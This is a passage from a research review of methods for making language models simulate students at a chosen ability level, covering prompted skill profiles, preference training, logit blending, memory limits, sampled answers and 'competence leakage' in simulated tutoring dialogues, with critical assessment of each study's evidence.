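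The correlations reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Asking the same models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14, so simulating the class clearly helped. When Acquaye and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers, estimated ability also rose from each level to the next.

The headline figures come from averaging three of Google's Gemma models, which performed best on these same questions. Selecting them this way slightly inflates the result. Averaging all ten models, which avoids this selection, gave correlations of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74. Single models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.78.

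Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated classes more accurately. Gemma-2-9b, which solved 72% of the questions itself, matched real pupils better than Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 92%. A weak model's own mistakes probably stand in for the pupils' mistakes, in which case the match depends less on the level description than it seems to.

Varying the pupils' first names by gender and ethnicity also helped, raising the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 in classes of 50 simulated by Gemma-2-9b. Acquaye and colleagues do not know why, but they note that the names may be triggering stereotypes about who does well at mathematics. When every pupil in a class had the same name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 for Eun to 0.77 for Inaaya, although the choice of name should make no difference.

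On 150 of Eedi's questions, the correlation fell to 0.31, only slightly above the 0.28 achieved by a model trained to predict difficulty from the question text. The level descriptions come from NAEP, so they may suit NAEP's own questions best.

Acquaye and colleagues also report no absolute errors, although they had the real percentages. Correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are, which is what Srivatsa and colleagues measured, so the two results don't contradict each other.

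The simulated pupils were also poor at choosing the same wrong answers as real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. If a question has three wrong options, picking one at random would match a third of the time.

### Lists of skills

A level description still ranks learners only from weak to strong, while a skill list can distinguish a pupil who cannot borrow in subtraction from one who cannot find a common denominator.

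Lu and Wang (2024) made an early attempt at this with a language model in *Generative Students*. They simulated students of heuristic evaluation, in which designers check a computer interface against ten rules of thumb, such as preventing errors or staying consistent. Each student's profile listed some rules as mastered and others as confused with each other, and left out the rest. For a mastered rule, the prompt included an example question that the student had answered correctly. For a confusion, it included a pair of rules and two example questions in which the student had mistaken each rule for the other. Lu and Wang had earlier tried saying only that the student was confused about one rule, but GPT-4 then either always picked that rule or never did.

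The study gave 20 multiple-choice questions to 45 simulated students. The most often quoted figures are for students with five mastered rules and one confused pair. They were correct 85.2% of the time when the right answer was a mastered rule and neither confused rule was an option, and 11.0% of the time when the right answer was a confused rule and its partner was also an option. These are the highest and lowest figures in the table. Accuracy was 72.4% when the right answer was a mastered rule and a confused rule was among the wrong options, and between 34.5% and 52.1% for rules the profile didn't mention.

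These percentages show that GPT-4 followed the profile. To find out whether the profiles resembled real students, Lu and Wang compared the simulated students' scores with those of 100 college students who had done the same questions as homework. The two groups' average scores per question had a correlation of 0.72. For students generated at random, each with a 70% chance of getting any question right, the correlation with the real students was −0.16.

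On one question, 33% of the real students but 53% of the simulated ones answered correctly, because most of the real students who failed had mixed up two rules that the instructor had not listed as a common confusion. A hand-written profile contains only the misunderstandings its author thought of. On another question, about 25% of the simulated students chose a tempting wrong rule that only 7% of the real ones chose, so stating a confusion in the profile can also make simulated students show it too often.

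Lu and Wang report that GPT-4 followed the profile better when they asked it to be a teacher predicting the student's answer than when they asked it to be the student. As the student, it tended to answer correctly despite the student's confusion. It also did better with one question at a time, because in a batch of 20, earlier answers began to override the profile. *HACHIMI-II* develops the prediction approach further, describing the learner in the third person and treating simulation as predicting her behaviour, on the grounds that role-play requires a model to suppress knowledge it has.

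In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) later measured how selectively a prompt can switch off a model's skills. They gave models a list of school mathematics skills marked as retained or forgotten, and checked whether losing one skill weakened the others. They found that prompts can produce selective gaps, but some models do this better than others.

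One of their measures, the controllability score, averages the accuracy on retained skills with the error rate on forgotten ones, so a perfect score requires a student who never slips and never guesses correctly. A real pupil who knows half the skills might get 90% right on those and 20% on the rest, for a score of only 0.85. Tuning a simulator to maximise this score would make its students unrealistically consistent.

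### Profiles from real answers

A developer can also find out what students get wrong by looking for patterns in their answers, instead of asking an instructor. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (Krishnan and Savelka, 2026) started from about 1.4 million answers that 4,918 students had given to Eedi's mathematics questions. It used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Five groups fitted the data best.

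Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a name and a description for each group, based on the five questions on which the group did best relative to the others and the five on which it did worst. One description, "The Conceptual Reasoner", is of a student who can explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number bigger but cannot work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then read each description alongside each question and estimated how likely such a student was to choose each option. A simple regression predicted each question's difficulty from its topic and the average and spread of the five students' estimated chances of success.

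The predictions explained 68.6% of the variance in difficulty, against 52.5% for the best earlier method. Krishnan and Savelka acknowledge that the comparison isn't clean, because the earlier figure comes from 327 questions and theirs from 900, with difficulties estimated separately in each study. More importantly for simulation, they did not run the same procedure without the profiles, so it's unclear how much of the gain the profiles produced. They also had data on the options each group had actually chosen, but did not check the predicted options against it. The regression can also correct for the error when all the simulated students are too able. The profiles are more likely than an instructor's guesses to describe real groups, but this study doesn't establish that a model given a profile will answer as the group does.

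### Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of a skill-based description with real answers. Their method, Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling, borrows from statistical models that infer a pupil's skills from her answers. It works in the opposite direction, giving a language model the skills and having it produce the answers.

Each of the five skills in their fraction test has two fixed descriptions, one for a pupil who has mastered it and one for a pupil who hasn't, and a profile consists of one of the two for every skill. The prompt tells the model that it is an experienced middle-school maths teacher and asks for the exact answer that this student would write to each problem. In shortened form, the borrowing pupil's profile would be [1, 1, 1, 0, 1]:

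- Basic fraction subtraction, mastered: she subtracts fractions that share a denominator and finds a common one for those that don't.
- Simplifying, mastered: she reduces fractions and turns improper ones into mixed numbers.
- Separating whole numbers from fractions, mastered: she can take a mixed number apart and put it back together.
- Borrowing, not mastered: she "cannot correctly execute borrowing in fraction subtraction, producing systematic errors".
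- Converting whole numbers to fractions, mastered: she knows that 2 is the same as 6/3 and uses this when a whole number stands alone.

If the model simulates the learner well, it will correctly answer 2/5 for 3 4/5 − 3 2/5, but it will answer 2 1/4 instead of 1 3/4 for 4 4/12 − 2 7/12.

The study had three conditions. In the first, the model had no profile and predicted a typical student's answers. In the second, each simulated pupil independently had a 50% chance of having each skill, so all 32 profiles were equally likely. In the third, the profiles appeared in the proportions that a diagnostic model had estimated for the 536 real pupils. Each of eight model configurations simulated 536 pupils in each condition, giving 192,960 answers in total.

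The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and human item difficulty, with the root-mean-square error in brackets. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the task at length before answering.

| Configuration | No profile | Random profiles | Real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning | 0.24 (6.31) | 0.86 (1.30) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.66 (3.96) | 0.83 (1.40) | 0.89 (0.73) |
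| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.08 (5.95) | 0.70 (1.07) | 0.75 (1.67) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.00 (6.57) | 0.54 (1.74) | 0.68 (2.12) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 (3.80) | 0.40 (2.70) | 0.45 (1.99) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 (4.46) | 0.74 (3.38) | 0.73 (3.50) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 (4.20) | 0.47 (3.65) | 0.51 (2.99) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 (4.50) | 0.42 (4.56) | 0.48 (3.78) |

Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning improved most. Its typical error in estimating the share of pupils who get each item right fell from 47 percentage points without profiles to 20 with random profiles and 10 with profiles in real proportions. The gain came from the skill descriptions. The third-person framing that Lu and Wang recommend cannot explain it, because the no-profile prompt also asked a teacher to predict a student's answers.

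Mastery profiles hardly helped the two Qwen models. Even with all five skills marked as mastered, the 27B model's simulated pupils did only about as well as the average real pupil. A profile can only restrict the skills a model already has, so the model has to be at least as able as the best pupil it plays.

Acquaye and colleagues found the reverse, that weaker models simulated classes better. The difference between the two kinds of prompt probably explains this. With a level description, the model has to come up with the mistakes itself, and a weak model already makes many. A skill profile requires the model to work out what someone without a certain skill would write, which is harder than solving the problem.

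Matching the real mix of pupils did not always help, and simulating each kind of pupil accurately matters more. The pupils simulated by DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning already scored 2.8 points out of 15 too high for a given profile. Using the real proportions put a third of them at full mastery, where they answer almost everything correctly, and the model's error rose from 1.07 to 1.67.

The simulated pupils' answers also varied too little. The 536 real pupils produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, and the most common pattern accounted for 10% of pupils. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 5 patterns without profiles and 133 with random profiles. With profiles in real proportions it produced only 56, and a single pattern covered 33% of the pupils, the same share that the profiles had placed at full mastery. The simulated pupils with full mastery apparently made none of the careless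 mistakes that real pupils make.

### How far to trust the result

The evidence comes from one test of 15 items. With so few items, a rank correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, so the further rise to 0.90 may be chance, though the jump from 0.24 to 0.86 is too large to dismiss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also generated each set of answers only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

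The models may also have been trained on this widely published test. Their poor results without profiles suggest that they had not simply memorised how hard each item is. But researchers have published which skills each item needs. A model that recognised the test might recall this mapping once the prompt named the skills, and so know which items to get wrong without analysing them.

For the third condition, Zhou, Liu and colleagues estimated the proportions of the profiles from the same 536 pupils whose answers they used to judge the result, and they describe this condition as an upper limit on what such information can contribute. A developer with a new test would not have that information. The random profiles achieved most of the improvement without it, so they are a fairer guide to what a developer could expect. However, they still depend on a list of skills that specialists had worked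 out for this test over many years.

Attempts on other material have gone badly. On the SAT algebra questions, seven existing ways of simulating the profiles left accuracy between 86.5% and 100%. Nobody has tried Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling on those questions. Fractions may be an easier case, because a subtraction takes a few named steps and an algebra word problem takes many more.

The main gap for anyone testing a tutor is that the borrowing pupil's profile includes systematic errors when she has to borrow but does not specify which ones. A pupil who subtracts the smaller fraction from the larger answers 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 with 2 1/3, while one who borrows but forgets to reduce the 4 to 3 answers 2 2/3. The profile fits both, and the study marked answers only as right or wrong, so it could not show whether a simulated pupil kept to one rule or switched between them. The obvious remedy is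 to add a sentence naming her rule, with a worked example in the style of Lu and Wang, and then to check that she gives the answer that rule produces (2 1/3 for the first rule) and not just any wrong answer.

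## Holding a model to an ability level by training, restricted memory or sampled answers

A student profile in a prompt works only if the model holds back skills it has, and strong models mostly don't. Developers have therefore tried training the model on real students' answers, blending it with a weaker model, hiding part of the material from it, or using a separate program to decide whether it should answer correctly. All of these methods bring scores down to more believable levels. Making answers wrong at random does that too, so a stricter test is whether simulated learners miss the same questions as real learners.

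### Training on preferences

SMART, the training method of Scarlatos and colleagues, starts from scored answers by real students. The researchers fit an IRT model to the scores, then fine-tune a small language model to reproduce each student's answer from the question, any accompanying reading passage, and the student's ability, written as a number to four decimal places.

After this step, the model's answers still followed the stated ability only loosely, probably because ordinary fine-tuning gives the ability number no special weight. SMART therefore adds a round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making one answer more probable and the other less so.

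The IRT model decides which answer to prefer. Suppose student *j*, with ability θ_j, answered item *i* and earned the score y_ij. Another student's answer to the same item, with score y_ik, can serve as the rejected answer if

P_i(y_ij | θ_j) − P_i(y_ik | θ_j) > ε

Here P_i(y | θ) is the probability that a learner of ability θ earns score y on item *i*, and ε is a threshold that excludes near-ties. The researchers pick a fixed number of qualifying answers at random, and student *j*'s own answer is the preferred answer in every pair.

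For a student at θ = −1 and an item of difficulty 1, the one-parameter model gives a 12% chance of a right answer and an 88% chance of a wrong one. If she got it wrong, her answer scores 0.76 higher than any correct answer, and training on the two as a pair teaches the model that a learner at −1 writes something like her answer. If she got it right by luck, no other answer scores lower than hers by the required margin, so she contributes no pairs.

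The rule therefore discards unexpected results. Among students of ability −1 who attempt an item of difficulty 0, 27% succeed, but only the 73% who fail produce pairs. This pushes the model towards the most likely score at each ability, whereas real students of the same ability get a mixture of scores. The rule also ignores the kind of error. For 4 1/3 − 2 2/3, the borrowing error 2 1/3 and the answer 7 earn the same score, so they never form a pair. The model can learn which wrong answer to give only from the fine-tuning.

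Scarlatos and colleagues tested SMART on two sets of answers. The first, from the US school-testing organisation Smarter Balanced, has about 85,000 answers by 63,000 students to 49 grade 6 reading items. The second, from the public collection CodeWorkout, has 10,834 first attempts by 246 college students at 50 Java exercises. In each round of testing, the researchers held back a fifth of the items. They used versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The table gives ability alignment.

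| Items and model size | Prompting | Fine-tuning only | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Reading, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Java, 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Java, 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The prompted models had never seen the numerical scale, so they received the ability in words, as one of ten levels from "minimal" to "mastery". Their figures were near zero, which shows that such small models make little use of a described level, though a large model might do better.

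It is hard to tell how good 0.77 is, because luck keeps the ceiling below 1 and a method that discards lucky answers could exceed that ceiling. Another problem is that the reading data contain 85,000 answers from 63,000 students, so most students answered only one item and their estimated ability comes entirely from that answer. The ability number in the training prompt therefore nearly restates the score that the answer should earn, which probably makes the two look more closely linked than they are.

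SMART is meant to predict the difficulty of new items, and its gain over plain fine-tuning on that task is much smaller. With the larger model, the Pearson correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.61 to 0.67 on the reading items but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on the Java items. Giving each new reading item the difficulty of the most similar old one reached 0.60 without any simulation. Each test contained only about ten items, so small differences mean little.

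SMART overestimated the difficulty of reading items that ask for a main idea, because even its high-ability simulated students tended to list facts from the passage. Some of its answers repeated the passage or went off topic, and the automatic grader often scored these incorrectly. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that these problems limit its use as a general student simulator.

CAP, a 2026 conference paper that Xu and colleagues cite, also aims to align student simulators to predict item difficulty, judging by its title through "cross-ability preferences". In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning and preference training gave much better results than the weakest methods on tutoring dialogues, but that performance was still limited.

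### Blending a strong model with a weak one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, run two models side by side and mix their logits before each token:

z(p) = (1 − p) · z_weak + p · z_strong

At p = 0 the output is the weak model's, and at p = 1 the strong model's.

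Suppose that only the right answer and one wrong answer compete. The right answer's logit is 4 higher than the wrong one's in the strong model and 2 lower in the weak model. If the mixture gives the strong model's logits weight p and the weak model's 1 − p, the right answer's logit is 6p − 2 higher in the mixture. The probability of the right answer is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(6p − 2))), which is 12% at p = 0, 50% at p = 1/3, 73% at p = 0.5 and 98% at p = 1. This is the Rasch model's formula with 6p − 2 in place of θ − b, so p behaves like an ability setting.

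However, Liu and colleagues made the mixture always choose the most probable token. In the example, a simulated pupil with p below 1/3 would always be wrong, and one with p above 1/3 would always be right. Two simulated pupils with the same p would give identical answers.

The weak model was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on wrong solutions that GPT-4o wrote on request. Some solutions contained conceptual errors (misunderstanding a principle) and others procedural errors (misapplying a step). GPT-4o also received the small model's own answer as a style guide, so that fine-tuning would change the model's mathematics more than its writing. On 12 ÷ (−4), a version trained only on conceptual errors ignored the minus sign and answered 3. A version trained only on procedural errors multiplied instead of dividing and answered 48. The second mistake looks more like a conceptual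 error than a procedural one, so the two categories overlap. A fluent wrong answer also isn't necessarily one that pupils give.

Without pupil data, the researchers space the values of p for the ability levels evenly between 0 and 1. If they know the average score at each level, they try many values of p on the same items and choose the one whose score is closest. For example, if pupils at some level average 50%, and the mixture scores 46% at p = 0.4 and 53% at p = 0.5, that level gets p = 0.5. Because p is chosen to match the average score, that match isn't evidence that the simulated pupils are realistic.

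Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the mixture's output probabilities move steadily closer to the strong model's as p rises. (The paper describes the divergence between them as increasing with p, but it decreases, reaching zero at p = 1.) A mixture closer to the strong model can still be less accurate. Suppose the weak model's logits for options A, B and C are 5, 0 and 4, and the strong model's are 0, 5 and 4. At p = 0.5, A and B each have 2.5 and C has 4, so the mixture picks an option that neither model would choose alone. Accuracy on a single question can therefore go up and down as p rises, and whether it rises on average has to be measured.

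The mixture's accuracy rose with ability level on 422 of Eedi's mathematics questions, whether there were three, five or seven levels. Prompted models sometimes put the levels in the wrong order, and when the prompt set the level by listing more or fewer pieces of knowledge, the lowest level scored highest. The mixture also ranked questions by difficulty more accurately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 without target scores and 0.46 with them, against 0.35 for the best prompt. These figures are for a strong model with 3 billion parameters. The correlations are modest, and knowing pupils' average scores added little.

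Adding random noise to the strong model also lowers its scores, but on a set of short science answers it produced text less like students' writing than the full method did. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of texts after converting them to numerical representations of meaning. On topics absent from the training data, the distance from real answers was 44.2 with noise, 36.9 with the small weak model before any training on errors, and 32.9 with the full method. Most of the improvement over noise therefore comes from using a weak model that writes coherently.

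Neither set of answers made it possible to check directly whether a simulated pupil at a given level answers like real pupils at that level. The Eedi data record only the option each pupil chose, and the science data don't include who wrote each answer. The method also weakens every skill together, so no value of p simulates a pupil who cannot borrow when subtracting but is otherwise competent. Because it adds the logits of two models token by token, the models must share a vocabulary and the developer must have access to their logits, which rules out most commercial models.

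A simpler alternative is to use a different model for each kind of student. Que, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, argue that a model's capacity has to match the student's ability. They assign models using cognitive diagnosis, which estimates a student's skills from their answers. A strong model then no longer has to imitate a novice. However, Li and colleagues' exam results suggest that a weak model's gaps often differ from people's.

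### Hiding the text

In reading comprehension, the developer can control what the simulated pupil knows because most of it is in the text. Balog and Bakken used this to limit the models in their Norwegian study, which has 750 questions about 156 texts. Without this limit, all six models had scored above 95% when playing typical fifth-graders, while the real pupils scored 69%.

In Balog and Bakken's Cognitively Bounded User Simulator, the model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts that seem important. The program then deletes the text and asks the question, so the model has only those facts to work from. The limit of four comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate that adults hold about four chunks of information in working memory. Balog and Bakken did not tune it on the pupils' answers.

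One question about a text on New Year's customs asks which colour of underwear people in Brazil wear to wish for love: yellow, red or green. If the four facts are about fireworks and food in other countries, the simulated pupil can't look the answer up and has to guess. A model may still guess red, because its general knowledge links red with love. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that the second step doesn't remove the model's general knowledge or its skill at eliminating options.

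Another version shows the model the question before it searches the text and lets it keep two facts. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B and, for comparison, results when answers are spoiled at random.

| Measure | Answers spoiled at random | Four main facts | Four facts picked at random from twelve | Two facts chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.238 |
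| JSD | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.475 |
| ECE | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.244 |
| Item difficulty, Pearson | 0.216 | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.455 |
| Item difficulty, Spearman | 0.065 | 0.297 | 0.266 | 0.304 |

Limiting the model's memory to four facts reduced the JSD from the prompted model's 0.679 to 0.093. Randomly spoiling answers gave 0.102, so most of the improvement is possible without modelling memory. The memory limit does better on ECE, but its correlation with real item difficulty is only 0.30, compared with 0.409 for random guessing and 0.895 between the two halves of the real pupils. The simulated pupils miss about the right number of questions, but largely different questions from the ones children miss.

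Keeping four facts chosen at random worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so how much the model remembers seems to matter more than which facts it remembers. But the random facts came from a set of twelve that the model had already judged important, and arbitrary details from the text might have given a different result.

Showing the model the question first raised the correlation to 0.455 but left average accuracy at about 92%. A strong model looking for an answer nearly always picks the right two facts, while a ten-year-old can search a page and still choose the wrong sentence.

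Balog and Bakken also tried telling the model in the prompt that it answers only about two in three questions correctly. Llama-3.3-70B did not follow the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did, and its JSD fell from 0.713 to 0.106, compared with 0.086 under the four-fact memory limit. Its Pearson correlation with item difficulty was 0.340, higher than the 0.304 with four facts. For Gemini, the prompt produced most of the JSD improvement that the memory limit did, but writing it requires knowing how well real pupils do, which the memory limit doesn't require.

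The limit also worked less well for some strong models. GPT-5.4's average score still differed from the pupils' by 0.129, and its item correlation was slightly lower than with the plain prompt. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 0.020 on the 668 of 750 questions that ask pupils to find information, but 0.167 on those that ask them to connect or judge it.

Every simulated pupil can remember the same number of facts, so any differences in their scores come from the texts they read and from chance, whereas a real weak reader does badly on one text after another. Memory capacity could in principle be used to set ability, but Balog and Bakken simulated only a typical fifth-grader. When they raised the capacity from two facts to twelve, the simulated scores moved away from real pupils' scores, while the correlation with item difficulty held steady or improved, so no single capacity was best on both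 measures.

Restricting the model's memory suits only tasks where the supplied material contains the necessary knowledge. Deleting text can't simulate a pupil who cannot borrow in subtraction, because the model learned subtraction in training.

### Deciding the answer outside the model

The surest way to stop a model from answering too well is to decide outside the model whether the simulated student is right. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, a program makes that decision, and the language model only writes the explanation.

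The researchers broke an algebra textbook into 864 small facts, for example that the first step in converting units is to multiply by a unit fraction. For each SAT question, they listed the facts that the official solution uses, called its chain. A Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph describes a student by the probability that she has mastered each fact. To simulate an answer, the program uses these probabilities to randomly draw whether she knows each fact in the chain. She answers correctly if she knows all of them, and otherwise picks a wrong option. The model receives the outcome and writes a first-person account that leads to it.

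Suppose a question needs three facts and the student has mastered each with probability 0.6. Her chance of having all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The researchers add a 5% chance of a careless slip on each fact she knows, which lowers this to 0.57³ = 0.185. The full version also leaves out facts that merely define a term, so if one of the three is a definition, her chance rises to 0.57² = 0.325. The simplest version has no slips but lets a student who fails guess among four options, which gives 0.216 + 0.784 × 0.25 = 0.41. The same student's chance of answering correctly therefore ranges from 19% to 41%, depending on rules that the researchers chose without pupil data.

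Sampling lowered accuracy on the 379 SAT questions from nearly 100% for every profile to 85.2% for a near-expert, 57.8% for an average student and 44.1% for a struggling one. The simulator produces the levels in this order by design, because higher probabilities in the chain mean a higher chance of success. A control that made the same number of errors but put them on random questions got 85.9%, 57.8% and 44.6%. Its monotonicity score, using Benedetto's measure, was 0.979, compared with 0.982 for the full method.

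The distribution of errors across skills is more informative. A profile weak on the early chapters had an error rate 21.7 percentage points higher on the skill it lacked than on the others, compared with 6.2 points for the control. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the College Board, which owns the SAT, supplied the skill labels and the researchers supplied the chains. For a profile with strong basics and weak advanced skills, the difference was only 7.9 points.

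The language model only writes an explanation that fits the outcome, and its stated answer matched the program's in all 1,895 cases. A model that doesn't convincingly imitate a weak student can apparently still argue for a wrong answer chosen for it. The check covers only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether a teacher would find the explanations believable.

The researchers did not compare the simulated students' answers with real students' answers, which they list as a limitation. They also designed the five profiles by hand. The study shows that sampling produces simulated students who differ in the intended ways, but it is unknown whether real students with the same knowledge would get 44% or 25% right.

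The method could also choose a wrong answer that reflects a particular misunderstanding. In one question, a driver whose car travels 25 miles on a gallon of gasoline costing $4 wants to spend $5 less each week. The right equation for the number of miles to cut is (4/25)*m* = 5. A student who turns the rate upside down gets (25/4)*m* = 5, an option the researchers linked to the facts about converting units. The program used such a link in only 19 of the 1,895 answers, although around 775 were wrong. It picked nearly all the other wrong options at random, so most of the errors are little help in identifying what the student misunderstands.

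The program also makes fresh draws for each question, so a student with a 0.6 chance of knowing how to convert units may know it on one question and not on the next. This is reasonable for a shaky skill but wrong for a stable misconception. Drawing each fact once per student and keeping the result would fix this. A developer could then also give the student a whole test or lesson without her knowledge changing at random between questions.

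### Controlling the work as well as the answer

A student writing a program makes many decisions, not just the one that a multiple-choice question requires. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) puts several parts of that process outside the language model's control. A statistical model, fitted to nine recorded sessions of real students, decides when the simulated student plans, writes code, debugs or checks her work, and for how long. The researchers can also block a skill, so that the student always gets it wrong and never mentions it until a tutor gives a hint about it.

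Two language-model roles then produce the simulated student's work. One sets the goal and gives an instruction, which may be mistaken, and the other writes code to carry it out. Keeping the roles apart stops the code-writer from correcting the instruction. When the simulated student is coding impulsively, the program also hides the details of error messages and shows only that something failed.

On a task that simulates a moving particle, a plainly prompted model succeeded in all 50 runs, usually in about six steps, while BEAGLE solved 10% within 30 steps. After BEAGLE made an error once, it made the same kind again in 86.2% of cases, against 7.8% for the prompted model. An older rule-based simulator that never solved the task reached 92.0%, so a high rate alone doesn't make a simulated student realistic. A comparison with 23 student sessions that the researchers had not used to build BEAGLE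 gives better evidence. BEAGLE's mix of writing, debugging and checking was much closer to those students' than the prompted model's was. When 71 people tried to tell its records from real students', they were right 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What the developer can set | What the researchers compared with real people |
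|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Thousands of scored student answers | One overall ability | Item difficulty and the text of answers |
| PS² | An open strong model and a weak one, plus invented errors; average scores are optional | One overall level | Item difficulty and the text of answers |
| Cognitively Bounded User Simulator | A text that contains the answers | How many facts the pupil keeps | Scores and item difficulty |
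| Stochastic Student Knowledge Graphs | Facts, chains and links to wrong options, checked by hand | The chance of knowing each fact | Nothing |
| BEAGLE | A few recorded sessions, a list of skills and tests that detect errors in each | Work habits and blocked skills | Behaviour and whole records of work |

The methods that need the least expert labour control only a general ability level or how much the simulated pupil remembers. To simulate the pupil who cannot borrow, a developer has to name the skills involved and specify which ones each problem requires. This is quick for fraction subtraction, but the 864 algebra facts covered a whole textbook, and every question still needed its own chain and a human check.

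It is too early to rank these methods. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* leaves PS² and BEAGLE out of its comparison, because PS² needs a fine-tuned weak model and BEAGLE handles long programming sessions instead of single multiple-choice questions. A fair comparison would give the same items to all the methods that can answer them, judge the results against real pupils' answers, and use randomly corrupted answers as a baseline.

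## Keeping the level, and letting it change, during a conversation

A simulated pupil can match its assigned level on written tests and still fail to keep to it in a lesson. A test takes one answer per question, whereas a teacher asks why, offers a hint and asks again, and each of these steps can prompt the model to use the correct method it already knows. Pupils can also learn during a lesson, so the assigned level should sometimes change.

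### Leaks under a teacher's questions

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, built simulated children for teachers to practise on, and Xu and colleagues studied the simulated children's errors. Cecilia, in grade 1, adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. Raphael, in grade 3, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. Caleb, in grade 5, has identified a white powder as baking soda but doesn't realise he could have done so without testing all five of its properties.

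Raphael makes the borrowing pupil's error with whole numbers. His profile also includes an instruction not to learn, because the teachers are practising how to draw out a child's thinking. If a teacher walks him through borrowing, he should follow the steps for that problem and return to his own method on the next.

Xu and colleagues call it competence leakage when a simulated learner shows knowledge or insight that the profile rules out, and they divide it into two kinds. Knowledge leakage is a correct answer or method that the learner shouldn't have. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, Raphael correctly said 295, although his rule gives 315. Metacognition leakage is awareness of one's own mistake, or learning, when the profile doesn't allow it. When a teacher offered a hint, Raphael replied that he thought he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller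 digit from the larger each time. A child who trusts his method would have said he was doing it right.

The study covers 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated children, with 3,339 utterances by the children. Human annotators marked 488 violations of the profiles. Four language models then sorted the violations by kind, and people decided the 22% on which fewer than three models agreed. The last two columns of the table show shares of the violations, not of the utterances.

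| Scenario | Model playing the child | Utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | GPT-4o | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | GPT-5.3-chat | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery substance, grade 5 | GPT-5.3-chat | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The other violations include under-competence, such as Raphael saying he didn't know how to subtract 70 from 120, although his rule gives 150. Xu and colleagues describe over-competence as the predominant fault in all three scenarios. That fits the subtraction and mystery-substance scenarios, but in the adding scenario the two kinds of leakage together make up at most 44% of the violations.

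The researchers chose these transcripts because each contained at least one violation. The 488 violations are about 15 per 100 utterances. Including conversations without violations would lower this rate, but the study does not show by how much.

### Replaying the leaks

To find out what brings a leak about, Xu and colleagues took leaks from the subtraction and mystery-substance scenarios and put the teacher's preceding question, which they call the trigger, to five model configurations. They did this in four ways, three times each:

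- **Single question.** The model receives the profile and the trigger alone. If the trigger makes no sense without its context, another model rewords it.
- **History in the instructions.** The earlier conversation goes into the model's standing instructions as a block of text, and the trigger follows as a message.
- **Original flow.** The model receives the earlier conversation as alternating messages, as though it had been playing the child from the start.
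- **Regenerated conversation.** The model really does play the child from the first question, and another model adjusts the teacher's lines where they no longer fit the child's replies.

The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, broke the profile again.

| Scenario | Single question | History in the instructions | Original flow | Regenerated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
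| Subtraction | 61.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Mystery substance | 21.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

These are recurrence rates, the chance of another violation at a point where the simulated child has already leaked once, so the 90.0% does not mean that Raphael leaks in nine out of ten replies.

The choice of cases also favours the single question. GPT-5.3-chat leaked in the middle of these conversations, so restoring them recreates conditions in which it is known to fail. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if conversation history had no general effect. The other models are better evidence because they played no part in choosing the cases, and most of them also did best with the single question. Earlier leaks in a transcript may add to the problem. If Raphael has already borrowed correctly once, the model has an example to follow, which would explain why the rates were lower when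 it generated its own history. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

The samples are also small, possibly as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, judging by the percentages. The four models that judged the new replies knew that the original reply had failed and why, which may have made them quicker to find fault. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of the roughly 200 majority verdicts they checked. The rise from 61.7% to 90.0% is probably real, but the one from 61.7% to 70.0% could be chance. Either way, a developer who tests a simulated pupil only with single questions is likely to underestimate how much it leaks.

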